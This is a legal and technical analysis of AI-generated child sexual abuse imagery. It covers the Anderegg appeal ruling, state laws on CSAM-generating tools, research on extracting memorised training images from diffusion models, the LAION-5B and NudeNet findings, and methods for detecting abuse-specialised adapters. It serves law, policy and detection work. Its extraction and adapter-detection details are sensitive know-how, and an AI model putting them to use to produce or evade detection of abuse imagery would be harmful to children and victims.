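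The Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit unanimously upheld the dismissal on 25 August 2026. The full opinion, in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), first addresses the government's attempts to distinguish *Stanley*. Prosecutors planned to prove that Anderegg's computer had crossed state lines and that he had downloaded Stable Diffusion from the internet. Judge Lee thought this made no difference, because the charge still punished Anderegg for what he kept at home. Stanley's film reels had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The government also argued that *Stanley* covers only obscene material about adults, but Lee held that *Stanley* depended on where the material was kept, not on its content.

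The judges then considered whether the government's reasons for protecting children could override *Stanley*, as they had in *Osborne*. Prosecutors gave essentially the four reasons the Supreme Court had rejected in 2002. That Court had left open the possibility of proving a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between virtual images and abuse, but Lee found that the government had only repeated its old arguments. The judges admitted misgivings about the result and said only the Supreme Court could change it.

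The reliance on *Free Speech Coalition* is debatable, because that case was about a ban that went beyond obscenity and so covered fully protected speech, whereas Anderegg's images were allegedly obscene. A reason too weak to justify banning protected speech might be strong enough for material that the Constitution protects only in the home. Lee could answer, on a fair reading of *Stanley*, that the right it recognized doesn't depend on whether the material is protected speech. But *Stanley* leaves it unclear how strong the government's reasons must be.

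The ruling also gives collectors less protection than it seems to. Anyone who has such an image must have made or received it, and the government can still prosecute either act. The Eighth Circuit rejected a man's claim that he could not be punished for receiving obscene anime images because they showed no real children. In March, his lawyers asked the Supreme Court to review the case (Hall and Carpenter, 2026, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*). In June, a jury in Springfield, Missouri, convicted another man of using an AI website to produce obscene images that depicted female celebrities as minors, the Justice Department reported.

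Anderegg still faces trial on the other three charges. The production and distribution charges each carry five to 20 years in prison. The government does not appear to have sought a rehearing or Supreme Court review by early December. The usual 90-day period for asking the Supreme Court to review the case ended on 23 November, although a justice can extend it.

Lee and one colleague wrote separately that Supreme Court guidance would help. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, also thinks the case shows that the Court needs to clarify the law. For now, the decision binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. WBAP's *First Amendment Protects At-Home Possession Of AI Child Sex Abuse Images* (2026) suggests that the decision may lead to a constitutional test of Texas law, but Texas judges do not have to follow it.

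### The dispute over harm

The dispute is about AI-generated pictures of children who don't exist. *Anderegg* does not protect AI-generated images that harm real children. For example, a new picture with a known victim's face injures her again, even if she wasn't photographed for it.

Lee raised an argument the government had not made, that if AI models learn from photographs of abuse, demand for AI images might increase demand for those photographs. In its market reasoning in 2002, the Supreme Court assumed that computer images could replace real ones, but images from such models would depend on real ones. Pfefferkorn makes a similar argument about a trade in training data. This may be the government's best remaining argument, though it needs evidence that such a trade exists and hardly applies to a model trained only on lawful pictures.

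Evidence that viewing the images leads to abuse is weaker. Lee cites a 2021 US Sentencing Commission finding that 43.9 per cent of offenders convicted of possession had also engaged in aggravating conduct before or during the offence. This figure does not show whether possession led to the other conduct or the reverse, and it covers convicted offenders, not people who view only fictional images. In 2012 the Commission reported that most research did not find that viewing such material causes sexual offences in people without other risk factors. Lee called the literature inconclusive.

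Synthetic images also take up investigators' time. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received about 36.2 million reports in 2023, of which roughly 4,700 involved generative AI, according to NAAG's *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* (2026). That was a tiny share, but the technology has spread since. Online services must report apparent abuse of real children and face almost no legal risk for reporting too much. Pfefferkorn therefore expects them to report all realistic material and leave analysts to determine which of it shows real children.

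This is a serious problem, but it comes mainly from people sharing images, and the government can still punish sharing. Pictures that never leave someone's laptop add nothing to the reporting queue, though they do add work if police seize the laptop and have to check thousands of them for real victims.

In 2002 Justice Clarence Thomas suggested that a ban on some virtual images might become justified if defendants could escape conviction by claiming that real photographs were computer-generated. Pfefferkorn replies that this defence has almost never worked. Defendants have to offer evidence about the particular images, and juries can judge the pictures without expert testimony. She adds that prosecutors' failure to prove a picture unlawful doesn't justify banning lawful pictures too, because that would treat acquitted people as guilty. Her principle is sound, but most of the trials she relies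 on took place before image generators became convincing, so they are weak evidence about what juries will do now.

### From a picture to a model

A person charged with possessing a model could argue that Anderegg was allowed to keep the pictures themselves, and that a model is further from any harm because it may never produce such a picture. The Supreme Court also said in *Free Speech Coalition* that the government may not ban speech because it raises the chance of a crime "at some indefinite future time".

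But a right to keep something does not include a right to the means of getting it. The Supreme Court has held that people who may keep obscene films at home have no right to buy them. Producing obscene images of minors is a federal crime, and Anderegg still faces trial on that charge. If that charge is constitutional, a model designed to make such images is a tool for committing a crime, and states already punish people who keep burglary tools for use in a break-in.

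The Seventh Circuit did not decide whether someone has a right to make an obscene image alone at home and show it to nobody. If a higher court recognises that right, a state will find it much harder to justify punishing someone for having a model used only in that way. The state could still point out that a model able to depict fictional children can often depict real ones too.

Section 1466A covers data that can be converted into images, so prosecutors could in theory persuade a court that a weights file is an obscene "visual depiction". Its owner could still claim, as Anderegg did, a right to keep it at home.

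### Speech, device or evidence

Courts have treated computer code as speech because programmers use it to communicate ideas. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did. The case for protecting weights is weaker, since nobody writes them line by line and people rarely read them for ideas.

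It makes more sense to treat a model as a device, and the Supreme Court said in a footnote to *Stanley* that the decision does not stop governments from banning possession of things like drugs and firearms. But restricting a device can still burden free speech, and in 1983 the Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers use. A ban on general-purpose image models would likewise burden a great deal of lawful expression. The burden would be much smaller if the ban covered only models designed for abuse imagery, and especially if it covered only those that depict identifiable children.

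Prosecutors can also use a model as evidence even if possessing it isn't a crime. The First Amendment allows them to use a person's speech to prove intent, so they could use a specialised model to help prove that its owner made or tried to make an illegal image. A general-purpose model would prove very little. This approach avoids the constitutional problem, but police can't act until they have evidence of another offence.

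### Three state laws

Several states have begun to regulate the tools directly, and they define them differently.

| | Texas | Tennessee | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Sole intent of producing CSAM | Designed for the purpose of creating sexual material that includes a minor | Lets users "nudify" a picture of an identifiable person |
| Who is covered | Developers and distributors | Anyone who knowingly possesses, distributes or produces the tool | Whoever owns or controls the service or software, and advertisers |
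| Possession alone | No | Yes | No |
| Main sanctions | Civil penalties | Prison | Damages and civil penalties |

Mai and colleagues describe the Texas law, the Responsible AI Governance Act of 2025, as a test of intent. The test is very narrow, because a developer who wants customers to make lawful adult pornography as well as abuse imagery could argue that abuse imagery was not the sole intent. The law does not punish people who merely keep a model, so *Stanley* is largely irrelevant to it.

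Tennessee's law is the closest to section 46A. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 741* (2025) made it a crime, from 1 July 2025, to "knowingly possess, distribute, or produce" such tools. Possession is a class E felony, distribution class C and production class B, according to PolicyRisk's *Tennessee SB 0741*. Courts must consider evidence such as the defendant's statements, advertisements for the tool and its real lawful uses.

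A table of new legislation by the Tennessee courts describes these factors as evidence of whether someone used or possessed a tool "with intent to create" the material. But the offence itself concerns what the tool was designed for, which can differ from what the person intended. Someone might keep a tool designed for abuse without planning to use it, or plan to misuse an ordinary one.

The Tennessee law is also the most vulnerable to a challenge based on *Anderegg*, because it punishes possession. A judge could avoid much of the problem by reading "a minor" to mean a real child, but then the law would not cover a model that produces only fictional children. Mai and colleagues report that there have been no prosecutions under laws of this kind, so no defendant has yet been able to raise the challenge.

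The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, in force since 1 August 2026, prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, program or other service from letting users nudify pictures, which means adding realistic intimate parts that the original did not show. The person in the picture can sue for up to three times their actual losses, and the state can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The law covers adults as well as children.

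Because Minnesota's nudification law applies only to identifiable people, it avoids the question in *Anderegg*. But MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* warns that the law may still face a First Amendment challenge because it restricts access to software, not just unlawful uses of it. The law exempts services that require "technical skill", which it defines as substantial individual skill and judgement in controlling the output. This protects photo-editing software. It's less clear whether the exemption covers a downloadable model that is hard to install but easy to use, since the definition refers to skill in controlling the output, not in setting up the software.

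### The five files

File A, the encrypted archive, is illegal to possess if it contains images of real children. If every image is obscene but fictional, the owner has the same defence as Anderegg, at least in the three states where the ruling binds federal courts. The defence covers only the home, so the owner could still be prosecuted for transporting the images if he had carried the laptop across a state line.

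Possessing File B, the general-purpose model, is lawful under all three state laws. A legislature that tried to ban it would have to justify restricting the lawful pictures people make with such models.

File C, the model with illegal images in its training set, is lawful to keep unless somebody designed it to produce abuse imagery, in which case Tennessee's law applies. A state would have a better constitutional case for banning models like C than for banning B, because real children appear in the training pictures. The ban would still need to protect owners who didn't know about those pictures.

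Keeping File D, the adapter made for abuse imagery, is a felony in Tennessee if the owner knows what it is. A constitutional defence would probably fail if the adapter depicts real victims. If it depicts only fictional children, the owner could rely on *Anderegg*, and the state would reply that making obscene images with it is still a crime. Texas's law applies to anyone who developed or distributed the adapter solely for abuse imagery, but not to someone who only keeps it.

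File E, the general model with the capability removed, is as lawful to keep as file B. The removal could matter to a company that offers E in Minnesota, where the test is whether users can still use it to nudify a picture of a real person.

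## What training on illegal images leaves in a model

The legal status of File C, the model with illegal images in its training set, depends partly on whether any of those images are still in it. Under the recovery reading, the weights count as an illegal image only if someone can recover one from them. Since 2023, computer scientists have run experiments that try to recover training images from models, using lawful pictures.

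Three claims about a model trained on illegal images need separate proof: that its developer possessed the images, that the weights contain them, and that the weights are the product of a crime. A developer might download thousands of illegal images and still produce a model that contains none of them.

### Memorisation and recoverability

A model has memorised a picture if it can produce a near-exact copy of it. The picture is recoverable by a particular person if they can extract that copy with the knowledge and equipment they have. A model may have memorised a photograph that nobody knows how to prompt it to produce.

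*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) defines an image x as extractable from a model f if an efficient procedure A, which does not receive x as an input, produces an image x̂ = A(f) such that ℓ(x, x̂) ≤ δ. ℓ measures the distance between two images, and δ is the largest distance at which they still count as the same picture.

The condition that A does not receive x rules out the trick with the holiday video, where a key tailored to the result turns any file into any picture. The result also depends on δ, which the researchers set at 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 for their main test. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02 on that scale. Stable Diffusion can produce a recognisable picture of Barack Obama, but the researchers did not count it as memorised because it was not close enough to any one training photograph. A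 court would have to set its own threshold.

### The extraction experiments

Nasr and colleagues tested an early version of Stable Diffusion trained on 160 million images. They chose the 350,000 training examples with the most near-duplicates, since models memorise repeated pictures far more often. They then generated 500 pictures from each example's caption, using different starting noise each time. If the same picture kept appearing, that suggested the model had memorised it.

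They reported 109 near copies, about 0.03 per cent of the examples they tried, though their subtotals (94 by the formal definition and 13 more by eye) add up to 107. More than half of the recovered pictures were photographs of a recognisable person.

This is probably much higher than the memorisation rate for a typical training picture, because the researchers searched where they expected to find copies. Most of the pictures they recovered had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set. When they tried the 10,000 most unusual pictures, they recovered none.

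Google's Imagen model did worse, memorising 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated examples. This overstates the difference between the two models, because the Imagen test covered only the top of the list. Imagen also reproduced three of the 500 most unusual pictures, each of which appeared only once in its training set. A model can therefore memorise a picture that isn't duplicated, although duplication makes memorisation much more likely.

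Developers can reduce memorisation by removing near-duplicates from the training data. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the paper that introduced Stable Diffusion 3, reports that this cut the number of potentially memorised examples fivefold. According to *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026), earlier research found that text captions matter about as much as duplicates, and that models which respond to text copy training images far more often than models which don't.

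*MMDT* (2025) compared several image models and found that they memorised concepts more strongly than exact pixels. For example, six open-source models tended to reproduce Getty's watermark, which appears on many different photographs. The comparison included Stable Diffusion 2 and DALL-E 3, which are now several years old, so it is weak evidence about the image models of late 2026.

A failed extraction doesn't prove that the weights contain no illegal images either. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers who always take a language model's most likely next word miss a lot of memorised text that other methods find. A defendant could still use a failed test to raise doubt.

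### One photograph, or ten

A prosecutor needs only one image, so even an average memorisation rate of 0.03 per cent matters. Suppose a training set includes 3,000 illegal images. At that rate, the model would memorise about one. If 2,999 appear once and the other appears 500 times, nearly all the risk of memorisation comes from that one image. It probably has so many copies because pictures of the victim have circulated for years.

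Adapters differ because people often train them on very few pictures. Wu, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models*, fine-tuned models on small sets of images, including ten paintings by each of 20 artists. By comparing each model before and after fine-tuning, they recovered about 20 per cent of the training images in most cases. They also recovered images from fine-tuned models that other people had posted on Hugging Face.

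The two rates aren't directly comparable because the studies measured similarity differently. Wu's team also had the original model and, by default, the captions used in training, which an ordinary owner might not have. A result for paintings also may not hold for abuse imagery. Even so, the gap between 0.03 and 20 per cent is large enough that an illegal picture is much more likely to be recoverable from File D, the adapter made to produce abuse imagery, than from File C.

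### Whether this makes weights convertible

In November 2026 Mai and colleagues reviewed the evidence for treating weights as convertible data and found it incomplete. They cite research showing that language models can compress data about as well as standard software, which suggests that the weights encode the training data in some form. But that research is about text, and compression does not guarantee that anyone can recover a particular picture. Mai and colleagues take the 109 near copies as a sign that models rarely memorise images in recoverable form, and that they do so mostly when the training data contains duplicates.

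Mai and colleagues consider the evidence on adapters even thinner. Researchers can sometimes tell from an adapter's weights what kind of content it specialises in, but the paper rightly treats this as weaker evidence than recovering an image. Mai and colleagues want systematic tests of whether people can reliably recover images from adapters. Wu's results are a start, and they make the case for convertibility somewhat stronger for small fine-tuned models than for large general ones.

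Gupta (2024) goes much further, arguing in *LAION and the Challenges of Preventing AI-Generated CSAM* that a model trained on abuse images is inherently able to produce near-exact replicas of them. The extraction experiments do not support so general a claim, since most attempts failed even with heavily duplicated images. Gupta thinks that US law in early 2024 probably did not cover such weights, and he wanted Congress to change it.

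### The LAION-5B investigation

LAION-5B, a dataset used to train Stable Diffusion, is a list of about 5.8 billion web links to images, with captions, published by the non-profit LAION. It doesn't contain the images themselves, so anyone who trains an image model on it has to download them.

In September 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory began checking the list after an outsider reported a suspicious entry. They were not allowed to look at abuse images, and the Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* states that they viewed none. Instead, they submitted links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetched each picture, reduced it to a digital fingerprint and compared it with those of known abuse images. Analysts at the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, who may lawfully view such material, then checked the matches where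 possible.

*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) combined this with exact file fingerprints, a search for entries similar to the confirmed ones, and automatic classifiers. Thiel's team found 3,226 suspected images, and outside experts validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023).

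LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023. It then compared its list with more than 16 million fingerprints from child-protection organisations and found 2,236 matching links, including Stanford's 1,008. LAION (2024) calls this an upper bound on the links to known abuse material, because many of the links were probably dead by then.

That is reasonable as an estimate of what people could still reach in 2024, but models could have learned from more. A link that was dead in 2024 may have worked when a developer downloaded the pictures two years earlier. Fingerprints also miss any image that child-protection organisations have not yet seen. Thiel told Hendrix (*Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, 2023) that about 30 per cent of the links his team checked were already offline. He guessed that the true number of illegal images might be two to five times what the team had found.

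If LAION had removed only the illegal links from its list, anyone with the old version could have found them by comparing the two. The replacement, Re-LAION-5B, released in August 2024, also omits tens of millions of other entries, which hides the illegal ones among them. A stricter version leaves out most sexually explicit pictures too.

### The models already trained

The new dataset did not change existing models. Fortune (2023) reported that Thiel wanted platforms to stop offering older versions of Stable Diffusion, particularly those that had no safeguards and that people often used for abuse. By September 2024 the company Runway had removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). But Thiel had already estimated that probably thousands of models were based on it.

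Other companies played down their connection to the data. Stability AI told 404 Media that it had used a filtered part of LAION-5B and that Runway, not Stability, had released Stable Diffusion 1.5. Google said it had used only an older LAION dataset, for a research version of Imagen that it never released.

LAION had published an automatic score with each entry for how likely the picture was to be unsafe, and it found that nearly all the illegal matches scored above 0.95 out of 1. A developer who left out the highest-scoring entries would have avoided most of the known abuse images. Training on LAION-5B therefore does not by itself show that a model learned from those images, and a prosecutor would also need to show which part of the dataset the developer used.

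None of this shows that Stable Diffusion can reproduce any of the illegal images. According to Thiel's report, as quoted by 404 Media, the images probably influenced what the models produce, though not necessarily by much. Thiel raises particular concern about repeated copies of the same image because they reinforce the likeness of specific victims. Extraction research suggests that models are also most likely to memorise these repeated images.

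### A nudity detector with the same problem

In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection examined NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to build software for detecting nudity. It found nearly 680 images of known or suspected child sexual abuse material or other harmful material involving minors. More than 120 showed identified or known victims (Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*).

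That is roughly one picture in 1,000, compared with about one in 1.8 million for Stanford's suspected images in LAION-5B. NudeNet also contained the pictures themselves, so anyone who downloaded it had the illegal images on their computer. The dataset had been available since June 2019. The centre found more than 250 academic works that cited or used the dataset or software trained on it. Of the 50 it examined more closely, 13 had used the pictures and 29 had relied on the detector.

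A nudity detector labels pictures and cannot generate abuse imagery, but its developers trained it on some. If illegal training data were enough to make weights unlawful, the 29 projects that used only the detector would be in legal trouble, along with the 13 that used the pictures.

### Whether the developer possessed the images

A developer that downloads billions of pictures to its own servers controls them and knows it has them, which is enough for possession under *Okoro*.

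An organisation's best defence in England would be that nobody there had seen the illegal images or had cause to suspect them. That was easier to argue before December 2023, and it would now be very hard for anyone who still has an unfiltered set of pictures from the old LAION-5B. According to 404 Media, a LAION engineer wrote in a public chat in 2021 that the team had tried to remove such material but that "there's no guarantee all of them are out". Still, a general awareness that the web contains illegal pictures falls short of a reason to suspect a particular download.

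The more serious offence of making an image is harder to prove. In *R v Smith* (2002) the Court of Appeal required a deliberate act by someone who knew the image was, or was likely to be, indecent. An automated download of a huge dataset would rarely meet that test.

Thiel told Hendrix that nobody was quite sure how the law applied to a thousand illegal images among almost six billion, since it is usually applied to people who acted more deliberately. In *The Legal & Technical Challenges of Computer-Generated CSAM*, an early 2024 episode of the podcast Moderated Content, Pfefferkorn argued that people who unknowingly downloaded the dataset should not be guilty of a crime. She is surely right about researchers who had no warning, but her argument seems weaker for a company that had the money to check its data and chose not to.

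This offence concerns possession of the training images themselves. A developer that deletes them no longer possesses them, though it may still be guilty of having possessed them earlier. Someone who later downloads the weights never possessed the images, unless the model has memorised one.

### Weights as the product of a crime

Some people think a model should be unlawful because of how the developer made it, even if no picture remains in it. The closest American precedent is a remedy called algorithmic disgorgement. The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection agency, uses it to make companies delete models built with improperly obtained data. The agency had used it in five cases by December 2023, according to 404 Media. One was a settlement with Amazon over children's voice recordings from its Alexa assistant. Another concerned a weight-loss app for children that had allegedly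 failed to verify parents' consent properly.

A deletion order is meant to stop a company from keeping what it gained from data it had no right to use. It doesn't require proof that a child's voice can be recovered from the model. Such an order would fit File C well because it would take away the benefit of careless data collection and recognise that victims have an interest in how companies use their pictures, even if no user can ever see them.

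But these are civil orders against the company that misused the data. They don't make the model contraband for everyone else, and they give little support for treating possession of the model as an offence.

Legislators could still prohibit people from knowingly keeping a model trained on photographs of real abuse, as Pfefferkorn suggested on Moderated Content. They would have to decide how far the ban extends to models derived from such a model. If it covers Stable Diffusion 1.5, it would presumably also cover the thousands of models that people built from it, including those made for landscapes or cartoons. Gupta raises the related problem of a model that learns from another model's output but never from the original photographs.

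It would be better to reserve deletion as a remedy against developers, since they chose the training data and can retrain the model. Most users had no say in the data and can't retrain the model.

### Why clean data does not prove incapacity

An image generator can draw a horse on the moon, although nobody has photographed one, because it can combine what it learned from separate pictures of horses and the moon. In the same way, a model can produce illegal images even if every picture in its training set was lawful.

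*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* explains that filtering out only the illegal images is not enough, because a model that has learned from lawful pictures of children and of adult sexual content may combine the two. A case study published by the Partnership on AI (2024), an industry and civil-society group, attributes the unusual risk of Stable Diffusion 1.5 partly to this combination and partly to the abuse images in its training data.

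An illegal output therefore does not prove that a model was trained on illegal images. If police find that File C can generate abuse imagery, that alone does not distinguish it from File B, the general-purpose model with no known abuse images in its training data. A developer who audits its dataset and finds no abuse images has good evidence that the weights contain no memorised abuse photograph. But the EU's safeguards duty concerns whether users can generate new abuse images, and the audit provides very little evidence that they can't.

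### Testing for a particular picture

Investigators may not need to recover a picture from a model to show that the model was trained on it. An image model is usually slightly better at removing noise from pictures it was trained on than from similar pictures outside its training set. Membership inference uses that difference to estimate whether a given picture was in that set.

In the strongest version of the test that Nasr and colleagues describe, researchers train several reference models, some with the picture and some without it, and see which group the suspect model resembles. On small models trained on a standard set of tiny pictures, a basic version detected more than 70 per cent of the training pictures while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the others. The test would be very expensive for a large image model, because training even one can cost millions of dollars.

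A false alarm rate of 1 per cent is still a serious problem if investigators screen many models. Suppose a website hosts 10,000 models, 10 of which were trained on illegal images. A test that detects 90 per cent of such models would flag 9 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 9,990, it produces about 100 false alarms. Only about 8 per cent of the flagged models would have been trained on illegal images.

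A stricter test raises fewer false alarms but misses more. Nasr and colleagues used a refined test to detect 44 per cent of the training pictures at a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. If a test of whole models performed equally well, it would flag about four tainted models and ten clean ones on the same website. That might justify investigating the flagged models further, but it would not justify an arrest.

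A flag is more likely to be right when police already have other evidence. Suppose they choose which adapters to test based on a seller's description or messages on a suspect's phone, and half of those adapters did learn from illegal images. Out of 200 adapters, the original test would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag about one, so a flag would be right about 99 per cent of the time.

These figures assume a single test of each model. An investigator might test one model for 1,000 known abuse images, and at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, a model trained on none of them would still produce about ten matches. The investigator also needs the images themselves, which very few organisations are legally allowed to hold.

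Mai and colleagues conclude that current methods don't consistently achieve the very low false alarm rates a court would need. They are more hopeful about small adapters that fit their training pictures too closely, as those made for abuse imagery often do. A reliable match would help prove what somebody made File D for, but it would not show that anyone can recover the picture from it.

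## How a court could tell a specialised model from a general one

Suppose police seize a laptop containing an image model and an adapter, but no prompts, no generated pictures and no messages about either file. Mai and colleagues use a similar case to show how hard the new tool offences may be to prove. Section 46A covers only things made or adapted for use in creating abuse images, and nothing on this laptop records why anyone made these files.

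Membership inference may help if investigators suspect that a particular picture was used in training and the law allows them to hold it. Otherwise they need another way to show what the adapter is for.

### Capability, propensity, specialisation and intent

A model has the capability to produce a kind of picture if some prompt will get it to do so. Its propensity is how readily it produces that kind compared with other kinds. A model is specialised if somebody trained or altered it to produce that kind. Intent is what the maker or owner meant to do, and measuring the file can give only indirect evidence of it.

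A general-purpose model can draw a lighthouse on request but rarely adds one to a picture of a beach. An adapter trained on 200 photographs of lighthouses may put one in almost every picture. Its maker probably wanted pictures of lighthouses, but may have been testing new training software.

The ability to generate prohibited content is the weakest evidence of a model's purpose, because File B, the general-purpose model, may have it too. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is worded more narrowly than the Youth Justice Legal Centre's commentary *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material* suggests. The commentary describes the new British offence as possession of AI models "which can create CSAM", a test under which File B could be illegal.

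Propensity is better evidence, but the result depends on which prompts the examiner chooses. Mai and colleagues suggest using item response theory, a method from psychometrics that estimates a hidden trait from a person's answers to questions of varying difficulty. A model that produces illegal pictures in response to innocuous prompts would score higher than one that produces them only when asked. Researchers have mostly applied the theory to language models so far. Measuring propensity directly would also mean producing the illegal pictures, so recent studies have looked for signs of specialisation instead.

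### Classifying adapters without making a picture

Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, introduced a method called Gaussian probing. They load an adapter into its base model, start from random noise and run the usual denoising steps without a prompt. Along the way they record activations, the intermediate numbers inside the network, and they never turn the result into an image. They repeat this with different noise and take the average:

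Φ(Δ) = (1/m) Σ H(Δ, νⱼ)

Here Δ is the adapter, νⱼ is one of m noise samples, and H is the average activation over the denoising steps. A simple classifier then learns from labelled adapters which averages go with which kind of training. The method assumes that a specialised adapter shifts the model's internal activity even without a prompt.

The team tested it on adapters specialised for CSAM, which stayed with organisations authorised to hold them. For comparison, they collected about 1,000 adapters for ordinary content and adult sexual content from CivitAI, a model-sharing site.

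| Base model | CSAM adapters tested | CSAM adapters detected | Ordinary adapters wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | All | Under 1% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 34 | All | Under 1% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | All | 4.21% |

For FLUX.1-dev, the newest and largest of the three, the researchers used only four samples of noise per adapter, compared with 512 for the others, because of computing and security constraints. That may partly explain the higher error rate.

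They also tried classifying the adapters from their raw weights, which worked much less well. These classifiers had AUROC scores between 0.68 and 0.87. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen CSAM adapter above a randomly chosen adapter of another kind, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

In a separate test on ordinary and adult adapters, the raw-weight classifier had partly learned to recognise incidental habits in how people train adapters. That would be a serious flaw in a criminal trial, because the classifier might flag a defendant's file because its training settings, rather than its subject, resembled those of illegal files. Gaussian probing did not show this weakness.

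### How much weight the result can bear

A perfect score on 18 adapters doesn't show that detection is near-perfect, because a method with a true detection rate of 85 per cent would still catch all 18 about one time in 20. The 74 FLUX adapters are better evidence, since a method would need a true rate of about 96 per cent to catch all 74 that often. Suriyakumar and colleagues present the results as evidence that the groups are separable in their data, and don't claim near-perfect detection in practice.

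The false alarms are harder to interpret. The classifier flagged roughly 2 to 4 per cent of the adult adapters as CSAM adapters, but the researchers point out that some of these may have been trained on abuse images, in which case the true error rate is lower. A defendant whose adapter was made for adult pornography could fairly argue that nobody knows how often the method misclassifies adapters like his.

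He might also ask how anyone established that the CSAM adapters were correctly labelled. The paper withholds details of how the team obtained and verified them, to avoid helping offenders find the adapters. That is a good reason not to publish the details, but a court would need some way to examine them. English judges deciding whether to admit expert evidence are supposed to consider the margin of uncertainty in the expert's method.

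Errors in screening uploads do less harm, because moderators can hold back a wrongly flagged adapter for further checks without anyone facing a criminal charge.

### Reading the adapter itself

*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) gets better results from an adapter's weights by keeping only the direction of the strongest change in each layer of the base model that the adapter changes. This doesn't require prompts, images or running the model, so an investigator could do it on an ordinary computer.

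The team, from the UK's AI Security Institute, trained 957 harmless adapters on subjects such as birds, textures and faces, and used no illegal material or adapters made for abuse. The apparent age of the faces was a lawful stand-in for the child-related part of CSAM. The AUROC for telling child, youth and adult faces apart was 0.993, against 0.967 for Gaussian probing. Across all seven subject categories, Gaussian probing was slightly ahead, at 0.986 to 0.976, and combining the two methods did better than either alone.

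These scores measure how well a method ranks adapters, but a court has to decide about a single adapter. When the weight-based classifier had to pick one of seven categories, its accuracy averaged only about 76 per cent across them. It mostly confused similar subjects, such as birds and other natural images, and age was the easiest category to recognise.

The age detector did not confidently assign an age group to any of the 627 adapters the team tested that had nothing to do with age. When the team trained further adapters on mixtures of adult and child faces, the detector's confidence that an adapter was about children rose with the share of child faces.

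Even so, an adapter trained on children's faces is not illegal. A parent might make one to illustrate a bedtime story with pictures of her own daughter, and this detector would presumably flag it. The combination of children and sexual content is what matters in court, and Africa and colleagues did not test for that or claim to detect it. Their method could help investigators decide which files to examine first, but so far it can't show that File D, the adapter made to produce abuse imagery, is a CSA image-generator.

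Gaussian probing is the more relevant evidence for now, because its developers tested it on the kind of model a court would have to assess. Both studies share authors with the paper by Mai and colleagues, so a court would have more reason to trust either method if an unconnected group repeated the work.

### What an adapter adds to its base model

A court could also compare the altered model with the original. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, recommend keeping a copy of the base model so that people can run the same tests on both versions. If the base model does not show a fault under standard tests, they think it is reasonable to attribute the fault to whoever modified the model.

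Their paper is about the EU's AI Act and product liability, which lead to regulatory duties and compensation. Mai and colleagues suggest the idea could also help identify illegal image generators. Liability for a fine-tuned model would then depend on its uplift, the harmful capability it adds to its base model.

In a hypothetical test with invented numbers, an authorised laboratory gives each of three models 1,000 neutral prompts, then 1,000 requests for illegal material, and counts the illegal pictures each one produces.

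| Model | From neutral prompts | From requests for illegal material |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 600 |
| Derivative 1, made for adult pornography | 5 | 620 |
| Derivative 2, made for abuse imagery | 600 | 650 |

The requests roughly measure capability. Derivative 1 adds 2 percentage points, which could easily be chance, and derivative 2 adds 5. A court that looked only at added capability would see little difference between the two, because the base model was already so capable. The neutral prompts measure propensity, which rises by 0.5 points in derivative 1 and 60 points in derivative 2.

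If the base model had produced only 10 illegal pictures on request, derivative 2 would have added 64 points of capability and the case would be easy. The strict version of the uplift test therefore gets weaker as general-purpose models become more capable, and a seller of specialised adapters could argue that customers gained almost nothing from them. Counting added propensity too would be better. Hacker and Holweg's test for a substantial modification is similar in that it covers risks the change amplifies as well as new ones.

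Uplift measures a model's effect rather than its maker's purpose. Derivative 1 might have produced 100 illegal pictures from neutral prompts because its maker chose his training data carelessly, and carelessness is probably not enough under section 46A. A large increase is good evidence of purpose when the maker has no other plausible explanation for it.

The comparison is also hard to carry out. An adapter has no rate of its own, so the result depends on which base model the laboratory pairs it with. The obvious choice is the one its maker trained it on. The tests in the hypothetical would produce hundreds of illegal pictures. Mai and colleagues note that when the task is a crime, researchers can't easily run a randomised trial, the usual way to measure how much a tool helps people.

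### Several components that work together

Both detection studies examine one adapter at a time. But a device may contain several models and tools that someone could use together to generate abuse images, even if none is clearly an abuse-image generator on its own.

Mai and colleagues cite research suggesting that image models combine skills multiplicatively. If a picture needs two independent skills and the model manages each half the time, it succeeds about a quarter of the time. If it manages each 90 per cent of the time, its success rate rises to 81 per cent. A combined ability can therefore appear quite suddenly as the separate skills improve, even if nobody trained the model for the combination.

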